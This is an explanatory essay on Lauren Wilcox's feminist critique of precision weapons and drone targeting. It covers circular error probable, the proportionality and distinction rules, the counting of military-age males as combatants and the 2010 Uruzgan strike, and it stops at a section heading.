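# Lauren Wilcox's critique of precision weapons, humane war and algorithmic targeting

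## Who is Lauren Wilcox, and what claim about modern weapons does the critique answer?

Lauren Wilcox is a feminist scholar of International Relations at the University of Cambridge who disputes the claim that precision weapons simply make war cleaner. Wilcox argues that guided bombs, drones and targeting software make new kinds of killing possible, and that the people who use them rely on ideas about gender and race to decide whom they may kill. The critique concerns precision warfare, which states wage mainly with guided bombs and missiles, from crewed aircraft or drones, against chosen buildings, objects or people.

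Wilcox studied at Macalester College and the London School of Economics before taking a doctorate in political science at the University of Minnesota. The University of Cambridge Centre for Gender Studies, on its page *Centre Director, UCCGS*, lists Wilcox as its director, as Associate Professor of Gender Studies and as a fellow of Selwyn College. Essays on force-feeding at Guantánamo Bay (2011) and on suicide bombing (2013) preceded chapters on the same subjects in Wilcox's first book. The argument about precision weapons and AI runs through four works:

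- *Bodies of Violence* (2015), a book that won two awards from sections of the International Studies Association. Its fifth chapter, "Body Counts", is about precision warfare.
- *Embodying Algorithmic War* (2017), an article on drone warfare that centres on the killing of 23 people in Uruzgan province, Afghanistan, in 2010.
- *Drones, Swarms, and Becoming-Insect* (2017), an article on drone swarms and the insect metaphors that surround them.
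- *No Humans in the Loop* (2023), a chapter on killer robots and race in the collection *Feminist AI*, whose printed edition the catalogue LibraryCat dates to 2024.

Wilcox has been working on a second book, *War Beyond the Human*, since at least 2017. CRASSH, a Cambridge research centre where Wilcox held a fellowship that year, describes the planned book as built around the figures of the drone, the swarm and the zombie.

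### The claim that precision makes war humane

Defenders of precision weapons argue that accurate bombs spare people near the target, drones keep their pilots out of danger, and lawyers are on hand to stop strikes that would break the law of war. Harold Koh made an unusually careful legal version of this argument in March 2010, when he was the State Department's legal adviser under President Obama. Koh was a former dean of Yale Law School and had earlier criticized drone strikes. He told the American Society of International Law that US targeting, including drone strikes, complied with all applicable law. A US Air Force association's magazine excerpted the speech as *Koh's Legal Case for Drones* (2010).

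The defence rests on two rules. Distinction requires an attacker to aim only at military targets, never at civilians. Proportionality forbids an attack if the attacker should expect it to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the concrete military advantage. Koh said US forces took "great care" to apply both rules when planning and carrying out attacks.

Koh then answered four objections. Some critics held that targeting a named enemy leader was unlawful in itself. Koh replied that members of an enemy armed group are lawful targets, and recalled that American airmen in the Second World War had tracked and shot down the aircraft carrying the architect of the attack on Pearl Harbor. Koh added that aiming at individuals narrows the use of force and so avoids wider harm to civilians. Koh told critics of drone technology that the law of war does not depend on the type of weapon,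 and that advanced weapons can bring better intelligence and fewer civilian casualties. Koh also rejected the charge of killing without due process, arguing that a state in an armed conflict does not owe its targets a legal hearing before it attacks them. Finally, Koh argued that the domestic ban on assassination did not cover lawful strikes on enemy leaders in war or self-defence.

This is a fairly strong legal argument, at least for anyone who accepts that the United States was in an armed conflict with al-Qaeda, but it offers little evidence about what happens where the bombs fall. Koh warned at the outset that a serving official could say only so much in public. He gave no casualty figures and did not explain how the "extremely robust" procedures for identifying targets worked, so the audience had to take them on trust.

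Both rules also permit more than they first seem to. Under proportionality, a commander who expects a strike on a weapons store to kill two civilians in the next house may still order it if their deaths would not be excessive compared with the advantage of destroying the store. The rule sets no fixed number at which deaths become excessive. It applies to what the attacker expects beforehand, so a strike that turns out far worse than anyone foresaw may have been lawful. But attackers also have a separate duty of precaution. Just Security's *Avoiding Collateral Damage on the Battlefield* explains that they must take all feasible steps to verify that a target is military, and must consider other weapons and tactics that would do less harm.

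Distinction requires somebody to place each person in one of two groups. In a war against an armed group without uniforms, the ICRC, the Red Cross body that promotes the law of war, puts fighters and civilians who are taking a direct part in the fighting in one group and everyone else in the other. The full text of the speech, also published by Air & Space Forces Magazine, describes how the government classified detainees by looking for evidence of membership in al-Qaeda or the Taliban, such as an oath of loyalty, training, or taking up positions with enemy forces. A government can question a prisoner about these things, but it is much harder to question someone seen on a video screen. Wilcox's interest begins with this difficulty. Wilcox writes on page 132 of *Bodies of Violence* that precision warfare aims at absolute discrimination between combatants and civilians, and that this aim presupposes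 absolute knowledge of the difference.

Wilcox concedes on page 134 of the book that current methods cause much less unintended destruction than earlier bombing did. In the Second World War, Wilcox notes, crews flying by day in good weather sometimes dropped thousands of bombs for a few to reach the target, and the target itself could cover hundreds of acres. Wilcox also describes the role of lawyers, but more narrowly than the popular claim that a lawyer checks every strike. In the book's account, targeting decisions "often" include legal analysis, and legal advisers review the video when crews have watched a site or a person for many hours or days.

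Guided bombs spread quickly. Wilcox writes that they made up 7 percent of all bombs dropped in the 1991 Gulf War and around 60 percent in the opening campaign in Afghanistan in 2001–02 (p. 133). *Military Operations* (2004), a report by the GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, puts the share at about 8 percent in 1991 and about 68 percent in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. These percentages show that the US military came to rely more on guided bombs, but they don't show how many bombs fell or how many people died.

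Much of the appeal of guided bombs was that they protected aircrew, who could attack from heights that ground fire could not reach. GAO counted this among the bombs' main benefits, but noted in the same report that crews find it harder to identify what they see from high altitude. In the 1999 Kosovo war, Serbian forces built decoy tanks out of milk cartons and decoy artillery out of stovepipes.

Defenders of autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action once activated, have since adopted the humane-war claim. Renic and Schwarz (2023) report in *Crimes of Dispassion* that these defenders expect the weapons to surpass human soldiers morally as well as militarily, because they would kill more precisely and without emotion.

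### What "precision" measures

"Precise" has a narrower technical meaning here than in everyday use. Engineers express a weapon's accuracy as its circular error probable (CEP), the radius around the aim point within which half of its shots land. A typical example is the Joint Direct Attack Munition (JDAM), a tail kit that turns an unguided bomb into a guided one. The kit uses satellite signals and an onboard navigation unit to steer the bomb to coordinates that the crew can load before take-off or change in flight. The U.S. Air Force's fact sheet *Joint Direct Attack Munition GBU-31/32/38* lists a CEP of 5 metres or less when the satellite signal is available.

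Half the bombs, then, land within 5 metres. Where the other half land depends on how the errors spread. Culpepper (1978), in *Statistical Analysis of Radial Error in Two Dimensions*, a US Army report, sets out the usual model. Suppose that the error to the left or right and the error long or short are independent, that each follows a normal (bell-shaped) curve centred on the aim point, and that both have the same standard deviation σ. The chance that a bomb lands farther than a distance r from the aim point is then exp(−r²/2σ²). Setting this chance to one half gives a CEP of about 1.18σ, and substituting that back removes σ altogether:

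share landing beyond r = 0.5^((r/CEP)²)

If the CEP is 5 metres and the distance is 10 metres, r/CEP is 2. Its square is 4, and 0.5 to the fourth power is one sixteenth, so about 6 bombs in 100 land more than 10 metres from the target. This matches Culpepper's table, which puts 94 percent of impacts within roughly two CEPs. About 1 bomb in 500 lands more than 15 metres away.

So the weapon is accurate if its guidance works. If an enemy jams the satellite signal, the listed CEP rises to as much as 30 metres, and by the same formula about 93 bombs in 100 would land more than 10 metres from the target. The formula also leaves out bombs that malfunction. In the 1998 and 1999 tests, the U.S. Air Force recorded 95 percent reliability, which it called unprecedented, but the other 5 percent may not have landed in the pattern the formula assumes.

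Wilcox's definition of the CEP is slightly loose, though this doesn't affect the argument. On page 133 she calls it "circular error probability" and describes it as an average distance from the target. The CEP is the median distance, and under the model above the average miss would be a little larger, about 5.3 metres.

The more serious limits of the CEP are in what it leaves out. It does not account for blast, so the Air Force lists the same CEP for a JDAM kit on a 500-pound bomb as on a 2,000-pound one, although the larger bomb does damage over a wider area. It also measures distance only from the aim point, which may itself be wrong. A bomb that flattened one of the milk-carton tanks in Kosovo would count as a perfect hit. Drawing on the International Relations scholar Maja Zehfuss, Wilcox notes on page 134 that the CEP excludes both the gap between where the target is and where the crew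 aims, and any intelligence errors. In one of the book's cases, the US tried to kill Saddam Hussein and some of his sons at a restaurant in April 2003, but they were not there, and the strike killed 14 civilians.

Wilcox's disagreement with defenders of precision weapons is more fundamental than the points above, which they can accept while arguing that better intelligence is the remedy. It draws on three ideas from feminist and social theory.

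### Embodiment, the posthuman and biopolitics

Embodiment is the idea that people act, perceive and are harmed as bodies, and that politics and technology help to form those bodies. Wilcox objects that International Relations, a field largely about war, has mostly treated bodies as inert things that violence happens to. Wilcox's alternative draws mainly on the American philosopher Judith Butler, who describes bodies as precarious, meaning that they depend on others for survival and even for their boundaries, and can die at any time. Butler also holds that social practices help to produce the kinds of people they seem merely to describe, and that some deaths consequently go ungrieved because the dead never fully counted. In war, this means that "militant" and "civilian" are partly products of how a military looks for them. Wilcox therefore argues, in a summary of the book reprinted in the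 Geographical Imaginations blog post *Bodies of violence*, that violence is productive as well as destructive because it remakes people and political worlds.

Alison Howell, a sympathetic reader, questioned this starting point in an online symposium that Geographical Imaginations excerpts. Howell objected that anti-racist, postcolonial and disability scholars have their own long traditions of thinking about bodies, which feminist theory should not absorb, and doubted that a single concept of "the body" could account for the differences between people. The objection has some force because Wilcox sets out to explain how race marks people for death.

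Wilcox uses "posthuman" to describe a view of the human as formed together with machines and information, with no fixed boundary between them. She does not mean robots or uploaded minds. The idea comes from Donna Haraway, whose figure of the cyborg mixes organism and machine so thoroughly that neither is the natural original, and from the literary scholar N. Katherine Hayles, who traced how computing and cybernetics taught people to think of themselves as processors of information. For example, what a drone crew can see, how far it can reach and whom it can kill all depend on cameras, satellites and analysts elsewhere, so it may be impossible to separate out what the humans alone decided.

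This does not make the posthuman a hopeful idea. Haraway's cyborg came out of military research, as Wilcox acknowledges on page 138, and Antoine Bousquet pointed out in the same symposium that an efficient military might welcome bodies with flexible boundaries because they are easier to fit into its systems. In the outline of the second book that CRASSH published, Wilcox also notes the criticism from theorists of race and gender that theories of the posthuman implicitly reproduce the old idea of "the human", including its assumptions about race and gender.

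Biopolitics is the French philosopher Michel Foucault's term for government that manages the life and health of populations. Foucault contrasted it with the older power of a sovereign, who ruled by killing subjects or letting them live. A government devoted to fostering life still kills, but it must present the deaths as necessary to keep its own population safe. Racism, in Foucault's special sense, draws the line between those who must live and those who must die. Wilcox finds this thinking in the routine calculations of a bombing campaign. A planner who weighs the odds of a miss and the expected number of civilian deaths against the value of the target is managing risk, much as an insurer or a public health office would. When civilians die, Wilcox writes on page 133, their deaths are treated as unavoidable accidents.

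## How, according to Wilcox, does precision make new violence possible?

Wilcox opens "Body Counts" with a drone strike on a house in Afghanistan. Brandon Bryant was helping a pilot operate the drone from a windowless container in New Mexico when the order to fire came. During the 16 seconds the missile took to arrive, a child walked around a corner and into view on the monitor. After the explosion, Bryant saw that the building had collapsed, but he could not see the child. He asked the pilot whether they had just killed a kid, and the pilot guessed that they had. They typed the question into a chat window, and someone they did not know, watching from a military command centre, answered that it had been a dog. When they reviewed the video, they saw that the figure had two legs.

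The story is based on what Bryant told a journalist. Wilcox retells it in *Bodies of Violence* to show how much detail the crew could see and how the decisions were spread over several people and machines (pp. 131–132). She returns to it as an example of a death that nobody recorded (p. 160).

### Why precision appeals to liberal states

Wilcox begins with three reasons why liberal states find precision weapons attractive (pp. 132–135). First, the weapons let states present civilian deaths as accidents rather than massacres. An air force that flattens a district has plainly chosen to kill the people in it, but one that aims at a single house and kills the family next door can call this a regrettable error and point to the care it took. Second, precision weapons suit governments that already think in terms of managing risk. Third, they expose the attacker to almost no danger.

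Wilcox draws on Elaine Scarry, who described war as a contest in which both sides injure each other to produce a winner and a loser. Wilcox argues that if only one side can injure, the violence is closer to torture. The comparison seems overdrawn for armed groups, which could still hide from drones and attack soldiers on the ground, but it fits the civilians living around them better.

Eric Bonds takes a similar view of the politics of "accidents" in a 2019 article on the US air war against Islamic State. According to a summary by Intimacies of Remote Warfare, a Utrecht University project, he argues that the language of law and care narrows what human rights groups can argue about. They ask whether a strike was proportionate, or whether the US government has admitted how many civilians it killed, instead of discussing the causes of the war and the alternatives to it. Wilcox makes much the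 same complaint about legal debates over drones (pp. 161–162). The complaint is partly right, but a group that proves a strike killed a family also gives the war's opponents evidence they can use.

### More places and people to attack

Wilcox argues that precision expanded the list of targets. Planners now use guided bombs and drones against targets in cities and residential areas that might once have been off limits (p. 133). Precision would be easier to defend if guided bombs had only replaced unguided ones against the same targets. In 1991 a bomb could destroy one building and leave the rest of the block standing. Later the US could target one person, which in Wilcox's view blurs the line between bombing and execution.

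*Bodies of Violence* describes the procedure that developed for using this ability (pp. 152–155). Under President Obama, officials "nominated" people for killing, several agencies discussed the names, and Obama approved them. A "disposition matrix" included factors such as how dangerous someone seemed and whether an allied country could make an arrest. A Justice Department white paper allowed a strike if a senior official judged that the person posed an imminent threat, but it did not require the person to be actively plotting an attack, and it set no geographical limit. In September 2011 the US killed Anwar al-Awlaki, a Muslim cleric and US citizen. Wilcox thinks this would have been much more difficult without drones. The targets also became less important. According to a 2010 report that Wilcox cites, drones had killed more than 12 times as many mid- and low-level fighters as named leaders.

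Koh defended attacks on individuals as a way to narrow the use of force, but whether they narrow it depends on what the US would otherwise have done. Firing a missile at one man is a narrower use of force than an invasion, but a wider one than arresting him or leaving him alone, and Wilcox points out that it rules out questioning him or putting him on trial. Many of her examples come from Pakistan's tribal areas, Yemen and Somalia, where a large American invasion was never very likely, so her comparison with arrest seems the better one there.

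### The operator in the kill chain

The military calls the sequence from finding a target to destroying it the kill chain. Wilcox explains it using the American strategist John Boyd's scheme, which divides a fighter's thinking into observing, orienting (working out what the information means), deciding and acting. In a drone strike, different people and machines do these jobs. A crew near the war zone launches the aircraft, and a second crew in Nevada or elsewhere takes control half an hour after take-off and hands it back half an hour before landing. Ground troops, commanders and intelligence analysts may watch the same video and send the crew advice or orders.

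Wilcox argues that this system treats the operator as an information processor. Following Hayles, she traces the idea to the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who tried to build a machine that could predict an aircraft's path, including its pilot's choices (p. 139). This required him to treat pilot and aircraft as a single calculable system.

Her evidence from drone crews is more mixed. The manufacturer Raytheon replaced a keyboard on its drone console with video-game controls after finding that thumbs were the most accurate and least tiring way to steer. Matt Martin, a drone pilot, wrote in a memoir of carrying missiles "beneath my wings". But engineers fit all sorts of machines to the human hand, and Martin may just have been writing vividly. These examples support the modest claim that no member of the crew sees, decides and acts alone, but they support much less well the stronger claim that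 there is no fixed boundary between person and machine.

An operator who works with information also encounters the target as information, such as a patch of heat on an infrared screen or the activity of a phone's SIM card. Someone far away can then reclassify what the crew sees by typing a word, as happened to Bryant. Wilcox concludes that the system produces people whom it can kill while erasing responsibility for their deaths (p. 164).

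### Distance and trauma

Wilcox looks for the explanation of drone killing in how the whole system codes the person on the screen. Many critics of air war instead blame distance, because a crew thousands of miles away finds it easy to kill people who are barely real to them. Wilcox rejects this explanation in *Bodies of Violence* (pp. 6, 136 and 156). Drone crews may watch a person for days and learn their daily habits, and they keep watching after the strike to confirm the death. Albert Aimar, an Air National Guard colonel, contrasted this with a fighter pilot, who drops a bomb at 500 or 600 miles an hour and is gone before it hits. If seeing the victim were enough to prevent killing, drone crews ought to be the most reluctant to fire, but they still do.

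This refutes the crude version of the distance argument but not a subtler one, because a crew can watch someone for a long time without seeing them well. Wilcox reports that people compare the view from a Predator drone to looking through a soda straw. Bryant's crew and the stranger in the chat could not agree on whether they had seen a child or a dog, though somebody standing in the street would have known. Wilcox doesn't compare how readily crews fire at different distances and with different image quality, which would be necessary to show that distance hardly matters.

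Wilcox uses drone operators' trauma to show that the military has not managed to turn them into mere processors. A study from around 2013 found that drone pilots suffered depression, anxiety and post-traumatic stress at rates similar to those of pilots who had deployed to Iraq and Afghanistan in crewed aircraft. Operators work shifts of 10 to 12 hours or more and then drive home to their families. One former RAF jet pilot said the strangest part was getting up, driving the kids to school and killing people. Wilcox takes this trauma as proof that operators remain bodies, which don't adapt as easily as military planners would like (pp. 148–150).

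That conclusion is reasonable, but the study can't show what caused the distress. Wilcox recognises that long shifts and the daily switch between war and family life could account for some of it. The distress also doesn't make the relationship mutual, because the operator sees the people below, who often can't see or hear the drone.

### Counting the dead in Pakistan

Wilcox describes the uncertainty about how many civilians have died as "an actively produced ignorance" (p. 158). By this she means that governments create the gap by the way they fight, so that better sensors will not close it in time. American and British officials declined to count civilian deaths in Iraq and Afghanistan, and one British official said in 2005 that no reliable method existed. The CIA's campaign in Pakistan was an official secret, which left outsiders with local press reports and interviews. In Vietnam, by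 contrast, the US measured progress by the number of enemy dead and kept very precise records. (Precise records need not be accurate, and officers whose superiors judged them by body counts had a reason to inflate them.)

The estimates for Pakistan show how wide the gap was. Wilcox collects figures from the analysts Kilcullen and Exum, Byman, US officials (as reported by Bergen and Tiedemann), and Plaw, who assessed four databases built on local media reports. Where a source gave a ratio, the table converts it into the civilian share of all deaths.

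| Estimate | Date | As stated | Civilian share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kilcullen and Exum | 2009 | 50 civilians for each militant | about 98% |
| Byman | 2009 | 10 civilians for each militant | about 91% |
| US officials | 2010 | just over 20 civilians and more than 400 fighters in two years | about 5% |
| Plaw | 2013 | range across four databases | 4–24% |

The highest estimate, Kilcullen and Exum's 50 civilians killed for every militant, looks weak. They put civilian deaths at over 700, which would imply only about 14 dead militants, so they must have counted militants very narrowly. The officials' figure is near the bottom of Plaw's range, but it depends on whom the government counted as a fighter, and officials presumed that men of military age were combatants.

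Wilcox cites the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, which estimated in 2014 that 381 strikes had killed between 2,537 and 3,646 people, or roughly 7 to 10 per strike. Applying Plaw's shares to those totals gives about 100 to 875 civilian deaths. This range is only a rough guide to scale, because the two sources cover different periods and count differently, and the strikes continued after 2014.

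Secrecy and refusals to count produced some of this ignorance. But ordinary work on press reports gave Plaw a far narrower range than the spread of claims in 2009 and 2010, so more data did help, even if it could not settle who was a civilian. Wilcox would add that a better count is not enough, since people can read an accurate number and still not regard the dead as worth mourning (p. 163).

### Does precision lead to more killing?

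Wilcox accepts that guided weapons cause much less unintended destruction than earlier bombing did. Total deaths can still rise if the number of strikes increases enough to outweigh any fall in the average deaths per strike.

In an invented example, a commander has 10 possible targets in open country and 40 in a city, and refuses any strike that he expects to kill more than 5 civilians. With unguided bombs, he expects 3 civilian deaths at each country target and 30 at each city target, so he attacks only in the country. Guided bombs then cut the expected deaths at every target by 90 percent, which brings all the city targets under his limit.

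| | Country targets | City targets | Strikes | Civilian deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unguided bombs | 10 attacked, 3 deaths each | 40 refused | 10 | 30 |
| Guided bombs | 10 attacked, 0.3 deaths each | 40 attacked, 3 deaths each | 50 | 123 |

A strike on any given target is now less dangerous to the people nearby, and average civilian deaths per strike have fallen from 3 to about 2.5. Yet four times as many civilians die in total, even though the commander has followed the same rule throughout. With fewer than nine city targets, the total would have fallen. The example therefore shows that Wilcox's mechanism can work, but we would need evidence to know how often it does.

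That evidence is thin. The Project on Defense Alternatives notes that destroying a target may now take an eighth of the aircraft and 2 percent of the weapons it took in the Vietnam era. It warns that this is only a capacity to do less harm, and asks whether better targeting makes wars more frequent. According to an article on the website of CSBA, a Washington defence think tank, guided weapons appear to have had a significant independent effect on how the US uses force. Sewall, writing for the Air Force Research Institute, finds that modern US-led air campaigns cause surprisingly few civilian casualties by historical standards, which could be true even if better targeting also makes wars more frequent.

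Samuel Moyn, a professor at Yale Law School, has made the best-known argument that humane methods prolong war. Keenan's *The fight for humane war* presents Moyn's book *Humane* (2021) as an attempt to explain how and why the US has used force since the September 2001 attacks. Moyn argues that as war became less brutal, leaders found it politically easier to start and much easier to continue, and Americans stopped seriously debating whether to fight at all. But he writes mainly about law, and his humane war includes commando raids as well as drones, so even if he is right, it is unclear how much of the effect is due to precise weapons.

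Reviewers disagree about Moyn's argument. In Tocqueville 21's *Humane (Samuel Moyn)* (2021), a forum on the book, the historian Michael Brenes is convinced and the political scientist Mel Pavlik is more critical. A reviewer for the Modern War Institute at West Point finds it convincing "at least to a degree" that technology prolongs wars by reducing risk. Tocqueville 21's *The Horror and the Humanity* replies that sanctions and other alternatives to war also do terrible harm to civilians. The National Interest's *How Humane Wars are Inhumane* contains the objection that should worry Moyn most: if states gave up humane war, they would be far more likely to return to brutal war than to abolish war. Just Security's *Oh the Humanity* traces the worry about humane war back to Frederick the Great, who thought "short and lively" wars kinder than the polite ones that jurists imagined.

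Chavez and Gannon (2023) find that electoral politics affects how leaders fight as well as whether they fight, and that the preference for high-tech methods comes partly from politicians, not only from military culture. They observe that governments use lower-tech forces in operations with allies, who can share the risks and perhaps the blame. This suggests that leaders choose high-tech weapons to limit the political damage of a war, as Wilcox would expect, but it doesn't show that they would have stayed at peace without those weapons.

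The other study gives defenders of precision some support. In *Precision Weapons, Civilian Casualties, and Support for the Use of Force*, Walsh (2013) argues that precise weapons raise the public's expectations and so make people less tolerant of attacks that kill civilians. If so, precision restrains governments as well as tempting them to use force. But the restraint works only when the public hears about the deaths, so Wilcox's point about unrecorded deaths is important here.

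Wilcox also writes almost entirely about liberal states, while other governments have used precision for quite different purposes. The Loop's *How precision weapons make civilian suffering the point* describes Russian strikes on Ukraine's power grid, in which an accurate missile destroys a substation and leaves the nearby flats standing without heat, light or water. The article concludes that political systems, not precision, create restraint.

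None of this isolates the effect of precision on how often states go to war. That would require comparing similar crises with and without guided weapons, but the US has had them in every major war since 1991. Wilcox's claim that precision widened the range of targets is better supported than the claim that it causes more wars.

### McSorley's objection

The sociologist McSorley (2015), in *Violence, Norms and Embodiment*, admired Wilcox's book but doubted its method. Wilcox applies one framework to force-feeding, suicide bombing, airport security, precision warfare and humanitarian intervention. In each she finds what Butler calls normative violence, in which social norms deny some people recognition as fully human, often before anyone physically attacks them. McSorley asked where the framework would stop working, and whether it allows for any norm that isn't violent. He also raised the possibility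 that attackers sometimes kill because they are unsure who the enemy is, and that the killing creates the certainty they lacked.

Wilcox replied in *Theorizing Embodiment and Making Bodies 'Matter'* that the book was a specific intervention on the violence of the "war on terror", starting from feminist theory, and was never meant as a general theory of embodiment, which might be neither feasible nor desirable. This is a good answer to anyone who wanted a general theory, but a weaker one to McSorley, because a framework limited to five cases can still be one that no evidence from those cases could count against.

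This only partly weakens "Body Counts", though. In the same symposium, Pablo K (2015) observed in *Bodies, What Matter?* that a reader can agree with Wilcox about drone interfaces without adopting a feminist theory of the body. Readers can check each of the claims about city targets, safe attackers and missing records against evidence, whatever they think of Butler.

McSorley also asked what would happen to the theory if the people it describes could answer back. The voices in "Body Counts" are mostly those of drone crews, officers and officials, and the people under the drones appear largely as disputed numbers. *Bodies of Violence*, by contrast, opens with villagers in northern Afghanistan after a 2009 NATO airstrike on two hijacked fuel tankers. Village elders shared out burned bodies that nobody could identify, and then parts of bodies, among the families of the missing. One man who could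 not find his son took a piece of flesh to bury and called it his son.

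## How do gender and race enter into decisions about whom to kill?

In *Embodying Algorithmic War*, Wilcox examines how the people who use precision weapons decide who is an enemy, rather than what the weapons can hit. She applies the posthuman view and treats this decision as one that people still make, but together with machines. Her view differs from a common worry about drones, which is that data and machine intelligence are taking the decision away from humans.

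Wilcox distinguishes three "modes of embodiment", roughly the ways in which someone on the ground becomes a body that a drone system can act on. The algorithmic mode works through data and rules, such as a log of where a phone has been. The visual mode works through the video feed. The affective mode works through feeling, such as fear for nearby troops or eagerness to fire. Wilcox argues that together these modes reproduce gendered and racialized bodies and make possible a "necropolitics of massacre". Necropolitics is the philosopher Achille Mbembe's term for power exercised by deciding who may live and who must die.

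Wilcox argues that gender still enters into security decisions and is used in algorithmic killing, contrary to the idea that a perfected algorithm should remove questions of identity. One way to explain this is that a camera can often show whether someone is a man, but not what he intends. An analyst who needs a sign of intent may therefore use sex as a substitute. A sharper camera would make it easier to tell men from women without revealing any more about what the men are planning.

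### Patterns of life and signature strikes

In a targeted killing, officials pick out a particular person. In a signature strike, they attack people because their behaviour matches a pattern, without knowing their names. To find such patterns, analysts compile a record of someone's movements and contacts, called a pattern of life. Video supplies part of this record, and phone metadata can show which phones called each other, when and from where, though not what anyone said.

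Suppose a phone is at the same house most nights, its owner often calls a number linked to a militant, and it has twice travelled with other phones to a walled compound. An analyst might infer that the owner belongs to an armed group, but the same record would also fit the militant's cousin or a driver.

In the Geographical Imaginations post *Meatspace?*, the geographer Derek Gregory describes how analysts give targets code names and index numbers and plot their movements on grids of time and space, so they end up tracking a set of digital traces. He writes that the traces turn back into a human body when the missile lands. AOAV's *Military age males in US drone strikes* notes that the exact criteria for signature strikes remain unclear, and objects that the strikes often kill people for what they might do later.

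### Counting men as combatants

According to several officials, when the Obama administration counted the dead, it in effect counted every military-age male in a strike zone as a combatant unless explicit intelligence proved him innocent after his death. ABC News's *President Obama's Difficult, Deadly Decisions on Counter-Terrorism in Spotlight* (2012) quotes this account from a New York Times report.

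This is a rule for recording deaths, not for choosing targets, but it can hide targeting mistakes. If a hypothetical strike killed six known militants, three unidentified men and one woman, officials following the reported rule would record nine combatants and one civilian. If the three men were farmers, the true civilian share would be 40 percent instead of 10, and nobody reviewing the figures would see the mistake.

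The Council on Foreign Relations notes in *Targeted Killings and Signature Strikes* that military doctrine does not define "military-age male", although officials routinely use the term. Soldiers collecting biometric scans in unsecured parts of Afghanistan applied a similar label, "fighting-age males", to anyone from 15 to 70. The Council objects that such labels make people guilty by demography rather than evidence. They let an attacker rely on a man's sex and a guess at his age instead of asking, as the rule of distinction requires, whether he is fighting or belongs to an armed group.

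The counting rule also fits Wilcox's 2015 claim that drones kill some people who "can only be named innocent or militant in the aftermath". The reported rule counted men as militants by default. One official quoted by Common Dreams (2012) had doubts about this: "They count the corpses and they're not really sure who they are."

The government later denied applying such a blanket rule. The Office of the US Director of National Intelligence (ODNI 2016) wrote that males of military age may be non-combatants, and that the government did not deem all such males near a target to be combatants. This does not quite contradict the Times. Officials may have changed the practice after 2012, or they may have presumed that unidentified men were fighters while allowing for exceptions. The official totals for 2009 to 2015, as ASIL summarises them, were 473 strikes, 64 to 116 non-combatants killed and 2,372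 to 2,581 combatants killed. Civilians were therefore about 2 to 5 percent of those killed, a share low enough that classifying unidentified men differently could change it a great deal.

Being a man is only weak evidence of being a fighter, even if, as defenders of the label could reply, most fighters are men. In a hypothetical district of 1,000 men and 1,000 women, where 50 of the men and none of the women are fighters, a person picked at random has a 2.5 percent chance of being a fighter. Learning that the person is a man raises this to 5 percent. If half of the adults are men, knowing that someone is a man can at most double the probability. Knowing someone's sex can help to rule out women, but not to distinguish fighters from other men.

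The strike rules from President Trump's first term are better evidence that sex affected decisions to fire, and not only the records. Salon (2021), citing the Times, reports that the rules for certain countries often kept a standard of "near certainty" that no women or children would die, but required only "reasonable certainty" for civilian men. Men therefore had less protection even when they might be civilians. According to Local News 8's *New Biden counterterror strategy puts limits on drone use*, President Biden later returned policy to where it had stood at the end of Obama's presidency. Shoker (2018) describes an elaborate bureaucracy under Bush and Obama that relied on assumptions about gender to tell combatants from civilians.

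### The Uruzgan strike

Wilcox's main case is a US strike in Uruzgan province, Afghanistan, on 21 February 2010. The sociologist Alexander Holder reconstructs it in *The centrality of militarised drone operators in militarised drone operations*. At three in the morning, a US Special Forces team landed near the village of Khod with 30 Afghan soldiers and police to look for a Taliban explosives factory. They found the village deserted and heard radio messages, which they had intercepted, calling on fighters to prepare an attack. The team's air controller and the crew of a gunship overhead spotted vehicles heading towards the village, and a Predator drone crew in Nevada began to follow them.

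Gregory gives a timeline from the investigation file in the Geographical Imaginations post *Under Afghan Skies (3)*. At 5.34 the crew thought they saw a rifle and began calling the people in the vehicles "MAMs", for military-age males. Two minutes later, image analysts watching the same video in Florida reported at least one child. The sensor operator, who controlled the camera, swore and doubted that anyone would have kids out at that hour. The pilot complained that the analysts were quick to call kids but not a rifle. When the analysts reported two children, he told the air controller there were two "possible" children. At 5.40 the analysts reported that a man had helped a child into one of the vehicles. A minute later, the pilot saw what looked like a scuffle in the other vehicle and radioed that the group might be using human shields.

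Holder describes a long negotiation in which the children became "adolescents", a category the rules of engagement protected much less. The air controller said that a 12- or 13-year-old with a weapon was just as dangerous.

Shortly after six, the travellers stopped for the dawn prayer. One of the crew took this as proof that they were Taliban, saying "seriously, that's what they do". (Holder attributes the remark to the pilot, Gregory to the sensor operator.) The ground commander had meanwhile declared a precautionary alert so that aircraft would be ready if the Taliban attacked. By the time the alert reached the helicopter crews, it had become a report that troops were already fighting.

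By now the vehicles were driving west, away from Khod, a move the crew described as flanking. The ground commander authorised a strike, and at 8.46, after the Predator had watched the vehicles for nearly four hours, two Kiowa helicopters destroyed all three of them, 21 kilometres from the village. The survivors surrendered at once. The Predator crew noticed what looked like burqas, but the pilot answered that they had positively identified everyone as male. Someone reported women within six minutes of the strike, and the first children within 25 minutes.

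The passengers turned out to be unarmed Hazara civilians. The Taliban had persecuted the Hazaras, and the travellers had set out for Kandahar together in the dark for safety.

Wilcox puts the death toll at 23. The US military concluded that the strike killed as many as 16 people, while most early reports gave 27 and some estimates were as high as 33.

The exchange about burqas is probably the best evidence in the case for Wilcox's argument. The crew had already sorted the group by sex, and for a while they trusted that judgement over what they could see on the screen.

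### Race without a racial category

Wilcox calls the targeting racialized, although none of the rules or labels above includes a racial category. Officials can draw the line that Foucault called racism without using racial terms. *Bodies of Violence* adds that war itself racializes bodies (p. 3), so race is partly a product of how observers treat people.

In Uruzgan, the observers treated ordinary Afghan habits as signs of hostility. Gregory's timeline records the pilot saying that local men hid things in their "man dresses", so even the absence of a visible weapon became suspicious. The air controller thought that anyone with a vehicle in such a poor area probably had links to the Taliban. Gregory calls this way of watching "digital Orientalism". He cites a related argument by Christiane Wilke that people under drones must constantly show they are civilians by behaving in ways that distant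 strangers recognise as normal. The Hazara travellers' behaviour did not look normal to the observers because they were taking precautions against the Taliban.

The evidence about race is harder to interpret than the evidence about gender. The Afghan forces at Khod also found the vehicles suspicious. They told the Americans that nobody came down from there at night with their lights on, and that they had seen Taliban reinforcements arrive like this before. They knew the area and can hardly have found Afghan dress or dawn prayers strange. The intercepted messages had also given everyone good reason to expect an attack. Prejudice probably made the crew's fear worse, but a single case can't show by how much.

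### What Uruzgan can show about algorithmic war

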